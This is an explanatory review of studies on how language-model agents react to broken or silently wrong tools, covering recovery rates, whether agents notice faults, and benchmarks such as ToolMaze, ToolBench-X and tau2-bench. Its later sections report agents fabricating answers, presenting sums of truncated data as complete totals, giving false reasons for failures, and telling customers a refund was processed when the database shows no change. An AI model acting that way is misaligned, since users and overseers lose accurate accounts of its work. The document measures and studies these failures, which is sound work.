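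The recovery rate is useful because it leaves out runs in which the agent goes wrong before reaching the broken tool. Weak agents often do this, and such runs provide no evidence about recovery. Another of the benchmark's measures, recovery cost, handles these runs less well. It is meant to show how many unnecessary calls an agent makes after a fault. If six calls would have been enough and the agent used eight, the recovery cost is 1 − 6/8, or 25%. A run that fails after reaching the fault scores 100%, but a run that never reaches it scores 0% and still counts in the average.

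Agents that fail early therefore look efficient. With explicit transient faults, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B had a lower cost than GLM-5.1 (33% against 38%), although it completed far fewer tasks (40.5% against 60%). Its cost of 33% means that at most 33% of its runs failed after the agent met the fault. Since 59.5% of its runs failed overall, at least a quarter of all its runs must have failed without the agent reaching the broken tool.

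The figure of 3.66 is the ratio of two slopes. Zhu and colleagues plotted the pass rate with working tools and the recovery rate of six open models against their total number of parameters, on a logarithmic scale, and fitted a straight line to each measure. For every tenfold increase in size, the pass rate rose by 17.85 points and the recovery rate by 4.88 points. They conclude that recovery is a distinct ability, not a natural by-product of scale.

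Six models are few for such a fit, and they come from four developers who trained them differently. Two of them, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B and Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, are from the same family but differ in size by a factor of 11. Under the standard prompt, size made almost no difference within this family. The larger model passed 42.0% of tasks with working tools and the smaller one 41.5%, and their recovery rates, averaged over the four kinds of fault, were 29.6% and 29.5%. When the prompt warned of failures, the larger model led by 6.5 points on tasks with working tools and by about half as much, 3.2 points, on recovery. The fitted lines depend heavily on differences between developers and would probably change if the set included other models.

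The average recovery rate also had little room to rise, because half of it comes from silent faults, for which all six models scored between about 5% and 12% under the standard prompt. This result is important by itself, since the largest open models in the test were hardly better than the smallest at recovering from wrong data. But 3.66 should not be treated as a constant that predicts how the next, larger model will perform.

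Chen and colleagues' larger models sometimes lost fewer points, but they also differed in training, so the researchers do not present the pattern as a scaling law. Reasoning before each step may matter as much as size. In ToolBench-X, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B scored 41.9% with its reasoning mode on and 37.2% with it off. It is unclear whether reasoning helped the model recover from tool failures or use tools better in general, because Tian and colleagues did not report the same comparison for all tasks with working tools.

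### Trying again or finding out what went wrong

An agent that fails after a fault might have given up too soon, or it might have kept trying the wrong thing. Tian and colleagues tried to separate these explanations using 200 sampled tasks and five models. The models scored about 35 to 50 points lower with the faults than with working tools. The researchers then let the agents retry the tasks they had failed. In one condition, the agent got ten more rounds of interaction but no new information. In another, it got a short hint about what was wrong with the tools.

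Extra rounds raised the scores by 3.5 to 11.5 points, while the hints raised them by 25.5 to 35.5. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached 53.5% with more rounds and 77.5% with a hint. Tian and colleagues infer that agents mainly struggle to diagnose failures, and can usually work around a failure once they know what has gone wrong.

The experiment supports this, but whoever gave the hint had to know already that the run had failed and what the fault was. The agent therefore learned from the hint both that there was a problem and what it was. When a fault is silent, noticing the problem may be most of the difficulty. Because real fault detectors make mistakes, the gain is best read as an estimate of how much a perfect one could add.

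Immediately after their first failed call, agents called the same tool again in 44 to 76% of cases, depending on the model, and ended the task in fewer than 12%. Models that retried often did not consistently score higher. Doubao-Seed-2.0-Lite, which had the best overall score at 51.3%, retried often, but so did GPT-4o, which scored 35.9%. Some faults clear on a retry, but others need a changed call or a second source, so an agent that always retries can recover from only some of them.

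Tian and colleagues also sorted the failed runs by behaviour. In 48.6% the agent kept using tools without recovering, and in 26.7% it stopped early or gave an invalid answer. The boundaries between these groups are somewhat arbitrary because they depend on whether a run had more or fewer calls than the median. Another cut-off would change the percentages, but it would still be common for agents to keep using tools without recovering.

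Some designers try to improve diagnosis by having the agent think about its mistakes. Gupta compared two well-known designs. In ReAct, the model alternates between written reasoning and tool calls. Reflexion adds a step in which the model reviews a failure and revises its approach. ReAct recovered from 38 of the 47 faults it met (81%), and Reflexion from 35 of 52 (67%). Reflexion also made more extra calls after a fault, an average of 1.8 compared with 1.2 for ReAct.

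Gupta suggests that reflection may amplify the damage. This is plausible for a timeout, where an immediate retry is enough and a long analysis may lead the model to change a correct call. But with about 50 faults each, a difference of this size could easily arise by chance. The tasks were also short and the faults mostly simple, so the test could show little about whether reflection helps with harder diagnoses.

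### How often such faults occur in use

These pass rates depend on faults that researchers chose. Chen and colleagues describe their 40% setting as a stress test, not an estimate of how often real services fail. Zhu and colleagues weight their four kinds of fault equally. Tian and colleagues assign each task faults that suit its structure, and Gupta uses preset fault intensities. None of them derived fault rates from records of tools in use.

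A model's average depends heavily on the mix of faults. Claude Sonnet 4.6 averages 22% over the four kinds of fault in ToolMaze. If 90% of the faults were explicit and transient, and the other three kinds were equally common, the same model's average would be about 45%.

The losses a user would notice also depend on how many runs encounter a fault. Suppose 10% of runs do, and the ToolMaze results carry over. If all the faults are brief outages with an error message, the overall pass rate falls from 77% to about 74%. If they are all silent, it falls to about 70%, and most of the additional failures are wrong results with no error message. If only 1% of runs encounter a fault, the pass rate falls by less than one percentage point in either case.

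The newest models in these experiments, such as GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, date from the first half of 2026, and later models may handle the same faults better or worse. An operator who wants to estimate the losses in a particular service would need the current model's pass rate for each kind of fault and a record of how often each kind occurs. Timeouts and error codes appear in ordinary server logs, but silent failures are harder to count because a server that returns an outdated exchange rate normally logs the request as a success.

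## Experiments on whether agents notice a failure

An agent that emails the finance department only half of September's sales records may have overlooked the missing rows, or it may have noticed them and failed to fix the problem. These two failures need different fixes, so several groups of researchers have measured whether agents notice a problem separately from whether they complete the task.

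### The broken calculator

In *Tools Fail*, Sun, Min and colleagues (2024) generated 300 arithmetic problems, such as 9 × (20 + 7), and gave each one to language models with a calculator result they had altered by replacing a digit, shifting the magnitude or flipping the sign. A correct result of 25, for example, became 21, 205 or −25. The prompt did not mention that the calculator could be wrong. For comparison, they also gave the models the correct result, or no result at all. The table shows how many problems each model answered correctly. The figures without a calculator come from the best of three prompts.

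| Model | No calculator | Correct calculator | Broken calculator |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 85.3% | 98.7% | 22.7% |
| GPT-4 | 89.7% | 97.7% | 76.0% |
| Command-R | 63.3% | 86.3% | 16.0% |
| Command-R+ | 77.3% | 93.7% | 56.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 90.3% | 98.3% | 83.7% |

Every model did worse with the broken calculator than with none. Models often copied the wrong result and made up a justification for it. How much worse they did depended heavily on the prompt. When the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning and included worked examples, GPT-3.5 answered 87% of the problems correctly despite the broken calculator, while Command-R answered only 11% correctly.

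The researchers then gave the models the easier job of only accepting or rejecting the calculator's result. They added 300 correct results, so a model that guessed would be right half the time. When the models had no warning about the tool, their accuracy ranged from 62% for Command-R to 92% for GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5. GPT-3.5 judged 79% of the results correctly, so it could often recognise a wrong answer that it would otherwise have copied. Models rejected a wrong result more often when more of its characters had changed, while the numerical size of the error mattered much less.

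Sun and colleagues also studied errors that arose naturally in the software of a simulated household robot. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro had to judge the output of the robot's object detector and its action planner. They scored between 40 and 69 out of 100 on F1, a measure that penalises both misses and false alarms. The models often rejected object detector output whose mistakes did not matter for the task.

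Newer models still have this weakness. Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, gave 14 of them a tool that runs code and altered every number it returned. They multiplied or divided each number by a factor between 1.01 and 2, and flipped its sign in half of the problems. On average, agents gave the altered number as their final answer in 35.5% of the cases in which they saw it. Muse Glimmer did so in 4.9% of cases and GPT-5.4-nano in 60.4%, although GPT-5.4-nano solved 93.6% of such problems without a tool. When the factor was between about 2 and 101, the average was still 24.5%.

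When the researchers replaced the right answer in web search results with a plausible wrong one, the models adopted the wrong answer 68% of the time on average. Accepting a search result is often reasonable, because people give agents a search tool to find things the model does not know. But the models also adopted the wrong answer on 56% of the questions they had already answered correctly without searching. Four stronger models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4, did so on 33 to 40% of the questions they had known.

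Agents can also trust their tools too little. *When to Trust Tools?* (Xu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) examined the wrong answers of small open mathematics models that write and run code. In every combination of model and test set, at least 15% of the errors came from runs where the code returned the right answer but the model kept its own. An experiment that counted only how often agents question bad results would miss these errors and give a perfect score to an agent that questions everything.

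### Explicit errors, silent errors and false alarms

*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) measures how often agents report a problem when a tool fails and when it works. The 24 tasks come from the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, a benchmark that simulates file systems, trading accounts, travel bookings and similar services. In a typical task, the user makes five requests, one after another.

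The six models form three pairs. Each pair has a reasoning model, which writes out its thinking before it acts, and a related model that acts directly. The pairs are Claude Haiku 4.5 with and without thinking, DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3, and the thinking and instruct versions of Qwen3. Each model ran every task twice without a fault and twice with each of four faults, for a total of 1,440 runs. The faults were a timeout, a missing tool, a renamed parameter and a silently altered value. The silent fault changed a number by 20 to 60%, dropped an item from a list or replaced a field. Another 480 runs repeated the design with the Claude pair and an added instruction to check each result, bringing the total to 1,920.

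Each faulty run contained one fault, typically early, at the agent's third step. The benchmark's own solutions typically take seven calls. Kraishan's analysis leaves out the 226 runs in which the agent never made a call that would have triggered the fault.

To measure whether an agent noticed a failure, Kraishan had a language model read one tool call, its result and the agent's next words, and decide whether the agent treated the result as a problem. The model was not told whether the run contained a fault. Kraishan also labelled a random sample by hand to check the model's labels. The two agreed on 85.9% of the 92 runs that both had labelled, which gives a kappa of 0.69. If both had labelled at random while keeping their own shares of "yes" answers, they would have agreed on about 55% of runs. The actual agreement covers 69% of the gap between that figure and 100%, which is what kappa measures.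 This is good enough to compare large differences between conditions, but individual labels are often wrong.

Agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of runs with an explicit failure and 58.8% of runs with a silent one. The rate was nearly the same for every kind of explicit failure, between 91.2% and 91.6%. Timeouts and altered values both typically occurred at the second step of a run, so timing doesn't explain the gap between their rates.

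In fault-free runs where the call had succeeded, agents still reported a problem 26.8% of the time. Some of their reports after silent failures will therefore be coincidence, so the measured rate of 58.8% overstates how often they noticed these failures. If an agent that misses a fault still reports a problem 26.8% of the time, a true noticing rate of d would produce a measured rate of d + (1 − d) × 0.268. Setting this equal to 58.8% gives a true rate of about 44%, and the same correction lowers the figure for explicit failures to about 88%. This rough adjustment widens the gap between silent and explicit failures.

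The pooled rates are also weighted toward the two Claude models, which account for half of all runs because only they took part in the extra 480. With just 24 tasks, the pooled rate for silent failures is uncertain, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 46% to 71%.

Kraishan also does not estimate how many of the silent failures an agent could have caught. Some altered values contradicted something the agent knew, such as a fuel level higher than the tank could hold, or a list that had lost an item since the agent last read it. But a share price that is 20% too high may contradict nothing the agent knows, so even a perfect agent would have scored below 100%.

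Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *RITE*, controlled the comparison more tightly than Kraishan, whose agents each reached the fault by their own route. Zhang and colleagues gave ten models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, the same recorded histories from nine online-shopping workflows and let each model continue freely from there. Each history ended in a correct value, a plausible wrong value or an explicit failure. The researchers built 167 sets of three histories, one for each ending.

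The models noticed 21 to 34% of the wrong values and 47 to 59% of the explicit failures. Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest rate for wrong values and GPT-5.5 the highest for explicit failures. These rates are lower than Kraishan's partly because Zhang and colleagues define noticing more strictly. An agent had to identify the anomaly in its reasoning and then act on it, such as by calling the source again. The difference between the noticing rates for explicit and silent failures was 24 to 33 percentage points depending on the model, similar to Kraishan's 32.5. Zhang and colleagues don't report how often agents met this definition when the value was correct, so their rates can't be corrected for false alarms.

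Their results by type of error support the idea that detectability matters. Models noticed 34% of shifted numbers, but only 10 to 12% of cases where one category replaced another. If a record of an article about shares is labelled "cats", nothing in the record itself looks wrong, so an agent has to compare it with what it knows about the reader to notice the error.

### When two clean runs disagree

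Kraishan also tested whether agents still did the job after a fault, by comparing each faulty run with a fault-free run of the same model on the same task. An agent counted as recovered only if every recorded field matched. The usual method, comparing the final state of the simulated services with the benchmark's own solution, would count a model as failing to recover even if it couldn't do the task without a fault.

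Even two fault-free runs ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time, so a recovery rate of 60% may mean that a fault did almost no damage. Fault-free runs matched 84.4% of the time for Claude Haiku 4.5 without thinking and 41.7% of the time for three of the other models.

| Condition | Treated the result as a problem | Same final state as a fault-free run | Extra steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | 26.8% | 63.3% | 0.0 |
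| Timeout | 91.6% | 59.6% | 0.5 |
| Missing tool | 91.2% | 39.9% | 1.5 |
| Renamed parameter | 91.2% | 59.2% | 1.9 |
| Altered value | 58.8% | 60.4% | 0.6 |

Only the missing tool clearly lowered recovery. Runs with the other three faults differed from fault-free runs by 3 to 4 points, which random variation could explain, though the experiment is too small to rule out a modest loss. Treating a single clean run as the only right outcome would have made a timeout appear to cause a 40-point loss.

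The result for the missing tool is hard to interpret because Kraishan calls this the one fault that no retry can undo, but also writes that calls after a fault behave normally. If the tool stayed missing, many runs may have had no way to reach the original final state, because Kraishan chose the tool from the benchmark's own solution. The low rate would then reflect the tasks more than the agents' skill at recovering.

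Silent errors can cause harm that the last row doesn't reflect. The fault changed only what the agent read, and the data in the simulated service stayed correct. Suppose the manager in the sales example asks the agent only for the total, and the database returns 13,800 euros instead of 12,000. The agent reports 41,800 euros instead of 40,000. No record has changed, so the final state matches that of a clean run even though the manager has the wrong figure.

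*Outcome Monitors* (2026) found a similar gap using faults modelled on real production incidents. Wrong values spread to later steps in about a fifth of the runs where the researchers could track them, and about two thirds of those runs still passed.

Final states also make it hard to tell whether noticing a fault helps. In Kraishan's data, agents recovered in 55.6% of the runs in which they noticed the fault and 55.7% of those in which they did not, but these figures combine different kinds of fault. Agents nearly always noticed a missing tool and often couldn't recover from it, whereas they often missed an altered value that left the final state intact. Among runs with the same kind of fault, the odds of recovery were about 1.5 times as high when the agent noticed. When Kraishan also adjusted for differences between models, the ratio fell to 1.3, which could be due to chance.

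Zhang and colleagues scored the final answer instead of the state of the services, and an agent could obtain the correct value by calling the source tool again. Among runs in which the agent noticed a silent error, 66% succeeded if it made that call and 39% if it did not. The agents chose whether to make the call, so easier tasks or better models may explain part of this difference.

Kraishan found little sign that agents got stuck repeating identical calls. After a fault, they called the same tool at least three times in a row in 12 to 22% of runs, but usually changed the arguments. They made three or more identical calls in a row in less than 2% of faulty runs.

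### Do reasoning models notice less?

One might expect a model that thinks before it acts to check its tools more carefully. Kraishan compared each reasoning model with its sibling on the same task with the same fault. The table gives the reasoning model's rate minus its sibling's, in percentage points. "Replanning" means that the agent's first action after the fault used a different tool or different arguments from the action that failed.

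| Pair | Noticing | Replanning | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −6.2 | +4.3 | −1.9 |
| DeepSeek | −4.0 | +8.7 | −3.2 |
| Qwen3 | −16.6 | +17.8 | −2.5 |
| All pairs | −9.3 | +10.4 | −2.4 |

The reasoning models noticed failures less often and replanned more often, and the small difference in recovery could easily be due to chance. Kraishan suggests that thinking helps a model more with finding another course of action than with checking a value.

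Some of the pattern could come from how Kraishan defined and measured noticing and replanning. The judge looked at what the agent said after the result, so if a reasoning model spotted the problem while thinking and changed its next call without comment, the judge could have recorded replanning but no noticing. Replanning is also an odd measure for silent failures. An agent that overlooks a wrong value normally goes on to its next step, which counts as replanning because it is a different action. After a timeout, the right response is often to repeat the same call, which does not count. The data therefore do not show that the reasoning models responded better.

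Three pairs are also too few to support a claim about reasoning models in general. Only the Qwen3 pair showed reliable differences in both noticing and replanning. The Claude pair's difference in noticing disappeared in another reasonable statistical analysis. DeepSeek-R1 sometimes wrote its tool calls as ordinary text, so the software never ran them. All six models date from 2025 or earlier, and the reasoning models had a fairly low thinking limit of 2,048 tokens (words or pieces of words).

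Yang and colleagues found the opposite pattern with two sizes of Qwen3. With the code tool, thinking reduced the share of moderately wrong numbers that the larger model adopted from 38% to 19%, and the smaller model's share from 52% to 39%. Thinking also reduced adoption with the other two tools, web search and a second language model that summarises documents. The two sets of results don't necessarily conflict. Yang and colleagues looked at the final answer, so an agent got credit for rejecting a wrong number even if it never mentioned the problem. Their arithmetic problems also let a model work out the right number itself, which an agent can't do for the contents of a database it hasn't seen. Thinking raised the larger model's accuracy on these problems without tools from 69% to 91%.

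Reasoning mode also performed better in ToolBench-X, but that comparison did not measure whether agents noticed failures. Whether reasoning helps probably depends on whether the agent has enough information to check the result.

### Looking for the failure in the model's probabilities

An agent may react to a bad result without writing anything about it. Xu, Pedersen and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness Analysis of Agentic AI to Inconsistent and Incomplete Tool Responses*, looked for such reactions in the probabilities that the model Qwen3-8B assigned to text and actions. They used customer-service tasks from a simulated shop and changed the result of one order lookup. They replaced the result with an error message, gave the order the wrong status, or gave it a payment method that did not belong to the customer. Both wrong values had a valid format.

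The researchers first measured how surprising the model found the returned text. For a text x of |x| tokens and a context c, surprise is

S(x) = −(1/|x|) log P(x | c),

where P(x | c) is the probability that the model assigns to the text in that context. They calculated S₀ with only the description of the tool as context and S₁ with the whole conversation added. The gap, G = S₁ − S₀, should be negative for a correct result, because the conversation makes the result easier to predict. Suppose the model gives every token a probability of 0.5 from the tool description alone and 0.8 with the conversation. S₀ is then 0.69, S₁ is 0.22 and G is −0.47. If the result contradicts the conversation and the second probability falls to 0.6, G rises to −0.18.

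They also calculated the probability of each of the agent's 17 possible next actions (16 tool calls and a reply to the customer). From these probabilities, they calculated the entropy, H = −Σ πⱼ log πⱼ, where πⱼ is the probability of action j. Entropy is zero when one action has probability 1 and highest when all 17 are equally likely.

The error message was easy to identify because it was more surprising than the true result in all 53 tasks, even with only the tool description as context. The wrong payment method looked normal by that measure, but it raised G in 30 of the 31 cases where the correct method had appeared earlier in the conversation, and in none of the six where it had not. The wrong order status raised G in only 26 of 46 cases, little better than chance. To notice that the status was wrong, the model would have had to connect it with the customer's description of the order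 or with the shop's rules.

Entropy revealed little, because the model was usually almost certain of its next action whether the result was right or wrong. The action it preferred was more informative. When an error message changed the preferred action, in 16 of 28 cases the new action was a tool that reads data again. When the wrong status changed it, the new action was never one of those tools, and in 9 of 15 cases it was one that changes the shop's records. The wrong payment method never changed the preferred action.

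The surprise measure therefore missed the wrong status, the error most likely to push the agent into a harmful action, and the action measure missed the wrong payment method. The researchers propose combining the two, but an operator could not yet use them as an alarm, because the experiments compared each altered result with the true one at the same point in the same task, and an operator doesn't have the true result. The researchers also replayed the benchmark's correct sequence of calls and recorded what the model would have preferred to do, rather than letting the agent act freely.

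The experiment covered one small model and one kind of lookup. Xu and colleagues expect both measures to miss a false result that doesn't contradict anything in the conversation, such as an invented note about the shop's returns policy, but they did not test this.

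## Experiments on giving up and inventing results

Whether or not an agent notices a failure, the user mostly sees its final answer. If the sales database returns only half of September's rows, the agent can get the rest another way, tell the manager the data are incomplete, or email a total that is too low.

### How runs end when a tool breaks

Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, tested agents on real files, small databases and a local web server. The agents had eight tools, and each of the 30 tasks required a minimum of two to seven calls. The researchers designed every task with an alternative route to the answer, so an agent could still succeed after a tool failed.

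The researchers used nine kinds of fault. Timeouts, network errors and locked databases were transient, and each retry had a 50% chance of working. The other six, including denied permission and partial results, lasted for the whole task. Four models attempted each task three times with each fault that applied to it, which produced 2,100 runs with faults. The researchers also tested a monitoring model and modified prompts, but the results below come from agents without either.

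A judge model, Claude Opus 5.5, compared each final answer with the true one. A right answer counted as correct even if the agent had taken a detour, and a wrong or unsupported value counted as fabrication. Everything else counted as "honest failure", including reports that the data were unavailable, answers that stated no result, and runs that ended without an answer. The researchers had first tried finer labels, such as "retry loop" and "drift", but two judge models agreed on these in only 67% of a sample of 216 runs, compared with 94% for the three outcomes.

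| Model | Correct | Fabricated | Honest failure | Fabricated, as a share of unsuccessful runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18.9% | 25.9% | 55.2% | 32% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 33.0% | 18.7% | 48.4% | 28% |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 67.6% | 5.5% | 26.9% | 17% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 62.9% | 19.0% | 18.1% | 51% |
| All four | 45.6% | 17.3% | 37.1% | 32% |

Claude Haiku 4.5 got the right answer almost as often as DeepSeek-V4, but when it failed, it gave a wrong answer about half the time, compared with about a sixth for DeepSeek-V4. So a user would have more reason to trust an answer from DeepSeek-V4.

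Some of these wrong answers may be unrelated to the faults, because an ordinary arithmetic mistake also counts as fabrication. Kaynar and colleagues also ran every task without faults, but they do not report the results. *ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) gives a rough idea of how often models err when their tools work. In 750 of its tasks, the agent needs a tool, and the tool returns a value that contradicts what the model probably remembers. Llama-3.1-8B called the tool but did not use the returned value in 30.4% of these tasks, compared with 2.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5. The tasks are simpler than those of Kaynar and colleagues, but the difference suggests that the small Llama model would make many of its mistakes even without faults. That explanation is less likely for Claude Haiku 4.5.

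The 19 models in ToolFailBench's main comparison rarely added invented details to what a working tool had returned, doing so in 0.13% to 2.42% of tasks. This rate excludes answers given without any successful call. Two other models, which Soni kept out of the ranking, made no valid calls, yet some of their answers cited a tool by name and gave plausible values.

### Half the data or none at all

The kind of fault made a large difference to how runs ended.

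| Fault | Fabricated | Honest failure | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial results | 38.3% | 22.2% | 39.5% |
| Malformed output | 16.4% | 28.1% | 55.6% |
| Permission denied | 15.3% | 78.1% | 6.6% |
| Timeout | 14.7% | 25.3% | 60.0% |
| Network error | 13.9% | 27.8% | 58.3% |
| Login required | 13.2% | 53.4% | 33.3% |
| Script ends with an error code | 11.1% | 33.3% | 55.6% |
| Not found | 11.1% | 30.3% | 58.6% |
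| Database locked | 6.1% | 38.6% | 55.3% |

Partial results led to the most fabrication in each model. In one example, an agent reported total revenue "across all rows" as $32,000 when the true figure was $48,750. The agent had correctly added up the rows it received, but the tool had returned only half of them.

The agent presented the sum of half the rows as the sum of all of them, as in the sales report that came to 22,550 dollars instead of 44,000. "Fabrication" is a misleading word for this because the agent did not make up any of the numbers it added, and a check for invented numbers would find none.

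The 38.3% figure probably understates how often truncated data mislead an agent. In 17 of the 324 runs assigned this fault, the agent never made the call that would have triggered it. In another 84, the fault changed nothing, for instance because the call returned a single row that could not be shortened. That leaves 223 runs with degraded data. If all 124 fabrications happened in those runs, the rate among them was 56%. The true rate is probably somewhat lower, since agents presumably also gave some wrong answers in the unaffected runs.

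Kaynar and colleagues conclude that how an agent fails depends more on the fault than on the model. In their data, the type of fault explains 6.1% of the variance in whether a run ends in fabrication, and the model explains 3.8%. Both shares are small, and their ratio depends on which faults and models the researchers included. Adding a fifth model as cautious as DeepSeek-V4, or removing partial results from the test, would change it. The finding that partial results were the worst fault for all four models is more reliable.

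### When an honest report is still abandonment

When the operating system denied permission to read a file, 78.1% of runs ended in honest failure and only 6.6% in a correct answer. An honest failure is much better for the user than a wrong figure. But the researchers gave each task a second route to the answer, so an agent that reported a locked file and stopped had abandoned a task it could have finished.

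It is unclear in how many of these runs the agent gave up. The honest-failure category includes agents that ran out of steps without answering, and the paper gives no separate count of them. The second route may also have been very hard to find. Kaynar and colleagues call permission denials "nearly unrecoverable", and they do not describe running each route under each fault to confirm that it worked. Tian and colleagues did run such a check on ToolBench-X.

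Another of their experiments shows that agents did not always fail for lack of ability. The normal setup prevented agents from changing a file's permissions. When the researchers lifted this restriction, DeepSeek-V4's success on the same 24 tasks rose from 9.7% to 81.9%, while Llama-3.1-8B's rose only from 0 to 4.2%. DeepSeek-V4 could repair the problem, but it rarely found the route that the designers had intended. Outside a test, someone may have locked the file on purpose, so the right response would be to stop and ask rather than risk overriding a decision that belongs to someone else.

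Short runs don't reliably show that an agent gave up either. On ToolBench-X, Doubao-Seed-2.0-Lite averaged 0.77 calls per tool listed in a task and GPT-4o averaged 0.95, yet Doubao-Seed-2.0-Lite solved far more tasks. Across the 12 models, Tian and colleagues found only a weak correlation (0.33) between the number of calls and accuracy. To tell whether an agent gave up, a researcher has to know which useful steps it could still have taken when it stopped.

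### Accepting bad data at first contact

Kaynar and colleagues argue that invented answers come from what they call silent ingestion, in which an agent accepts faulty data the first time it sees them, without retrying or flagging a problem, and builds its answer on them. This differs from the last resort one might expect, in which the agent retries a broken tool, fills its context with confusing errors, and makes something up as it runs out of steps.

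Their first evidence is how many times an agent repeated a call that had visibly failed. The table covers the persistent faults.

| Repeats of the failed call | Runs | Correct | Fabricated | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 1,322 | 45.1% | 20.7% | 34.3% |
| 2 | 84 | 19.0% | 11.9% | 69.0% |
| 3 or more | 129 | 10.9% | 7.0% | 82.2% |

These figures are evidence against the last-resort explanation, since agents that kept retrying fabricated least. But they do not show that retrying makes an agent more honest, because the researchers did not control how often agents retried, and the kind of fault affected both the number of retries and the outcome. A truncated result does not look like a failure, so runs with partial or malformed data land in the first row almost automatically. The published percentages imply that these two faults account for roughly 650 of the 1,322 runs in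 that row and 177 of its 274 fabrications. Without them, the row's fabrication rate drops from 20.7% to about 14%. Among runs with denied permission or a required login, the fabrication rate stayed between 11% and 15% however often the agent retried.

The high rate of honest failure in the last row may also be due to the 20-step limit. Agents that used many of their steps on a call that could never work were more likely to end without an answer, which counts as honest failure.

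The second piece of evidence comes from the 609 runs where a fault returned bad data. In 554 of them, the agent repeated the affected call at most once, and 27.8% of those runs ended in fabrication. Kaynar and colleagues take this as a sign that the agent accepted the data. It could also mean that the agent distrusted the data and went straight to another source, which would have been the better response because repeating the call returned degraded data again. Many of these runs ended with the right answer, so at least some agents must have found a way around the problem.

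A separate experiment gives stronger evidence. The researchers kept the task, the tool and the point of failure the same, and changed only what the tool returned. They used 27 tasks, with four models and three attempts each.

| What the tool returned | Correct | Fabricated | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading partial data | 42.0% | 35.2% | 22.8% |
| A valid but empty result | 55.6% | 19.8% | 24.7% |
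| A message that the data were unavailable | 60.5% | 16.0% | 23.5% |

Because the researchers chose the content, we can attribute the 19-point difference between partial data and a plain refusal to it. The refusal also led to more correct answers, while the rate of honest failure hardly changed. The clear refusal seems to have prompted many agents to look elsewhere and find the answer. They succeeded far more often than with locked files, probably because they could still get the same data through other tools.

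The effect varied by model. DeepSeek-V4 fabricated in 25% of runs with partial data and in none with a refusal. For Llama-3.1-8B the rates were 37% and 33%, so misleading data can explain only a small part of its wrong answers. The experiment did not record whether agents noticed that the data were incomplete, so some may have noticed and used them anyway.

### Questions that no tool can answer

In these tasks, the best response was usually to find a workaround. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, 2026) used tasks that had none. Its 1,024 questions were about invented company records, such as an account's balance or a product's stock. For each question, the model had to call the one tool provided. Every call returned the same unusable result, so the only correct response was to say that the lookup had failed.

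Suppose the account tool returns the balance as "#Zx!!". A model reports honestly if it replies that the service returned an unreadable value. It gives a false reason if it replies that it is not allowed to look up balances, because the tool exists to do that. It fabricates if it replies that the balance is 4,182.30 dollars. Sethi and colleagues call the combined rate of false reasons and fabrications the dishonest rate. Their main analysis uses the 688 questions that the tool's description covers, since on the others a model could truthfully reply that the tool did not provide the information.

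The main model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, was dishonest in 10.2% of cases with a neutral prompt. With a prompt typical of deployed agents, which includes an instruction to base the answer on the value the tool returns, the rate was 14.1%, nearly all of it fabrication. With the standard prompts of three popular software packages for building agents, the rate was 12.1% for smolagents, 13.4% for LlamaIndex and 24.7% for CrewAI, whose prompt has the most firmly worded demand for a final answer. The researchers read the prompts of nine packages and found no instructions for what to do when a tool fails.

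The upper end of this range is less certain than the lower end. For CrewAI and LlamaIndex, the researchers gave the model a prepared exchange instead of letting it call the tool live, and they used a wider set of questions. The comparison between the neutral and the deployment prompt is better supported, because three other models also fabricated more often with the deployment prompt, by 6 to 17 percentage points.

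Each result had the status "error" or "ok". The table shows the dishonest rate with the deployment prompt, based on 86 questions for each kind of failure.

| Failure | Status in the result | Dishonest responses |
|---|---|---|
| Server error | error | 0.0% |
| Timeout | error | 0.0% |
| Cut off before the value | ok | 3.5% |
| Empty | ok | 8.1% |
| Required field missing | ok | 14.0% |
| Outdated or expired | ok | 18.6% |
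| Unreadable characters | ok | 23.3% |
| Replaced by "[REDACTED]" | ok | 45.3% |

Sethi and colleagues conclude that the error flag almost entirely determines the rate of dishonesty. The results with an error flag are striking, but the design does not isolate the flag's effect, because no question was tested with the same content under both the "error" and "ok" flags. The rates for results marked "ok" also range from 3.5% to 45.3%, so something besides the flag must matter a great deal. Dishonesty was most common when some text appeared where the answer belonged, and least common when that place was visibly empty.

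The fabrication rate for redacted values includes answers that repeat the unusable text ("The current balance is #Zx!!") as well as those that make up a plausible sum. The paper does not report the two separately. A customer who reads that her balance is "[REDACTED]" will at least see that something is wrong, but she has no such clue if the model invents a number.

Truncation was among the least harmful faults in the tests of Sethi and colleagues and the most harmful in those of Kaynar and colleagues. The effects differed because Sethi and colleagues cut the result off before the requested value, so the model had nothing to report, whereas Kaynar and colleagues often removed rows from a table, and the remaining rows still added up to a believable total.

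In the longer tasks, an error message also did not guarantee an honest answer. The agents tested by Kaynar and colleagues gave a wrong answer in 14.7% of runs with a timeout, whereas Gemini 2.5 Flash gave none. The models differ, and an agent in a task with several steps has other data it can use to build an answer and more chances to make an ordinary mistake.

### Claiming success when no tool was broken

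Agents also misreport their work when every tool works. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) studied what he calls false success, in which an agent says it has completed a task but the records show otherwise. In one example, an airline agent tells a customer that it has changed the reservation and refunded 686 dollars, but the database contains neither change.

Advani analysed 9,876 published runs of eight models on tau2-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks, without injecting any faults. Of these runs, 1,730 had failed. He searched the agents' closing messages for phrases indicating completion, such as "has been processed", or failure, such as "I am unable". Agents claimed success in 36% of the failed runs, admitted failure or handed over in 44%, and were unclear in the rest. False claims of success occurred in about 6% of all runs. Advani also labelled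 200 of the failed runs by hand, and his labels matched the automatic ones in 91.5% of cases.

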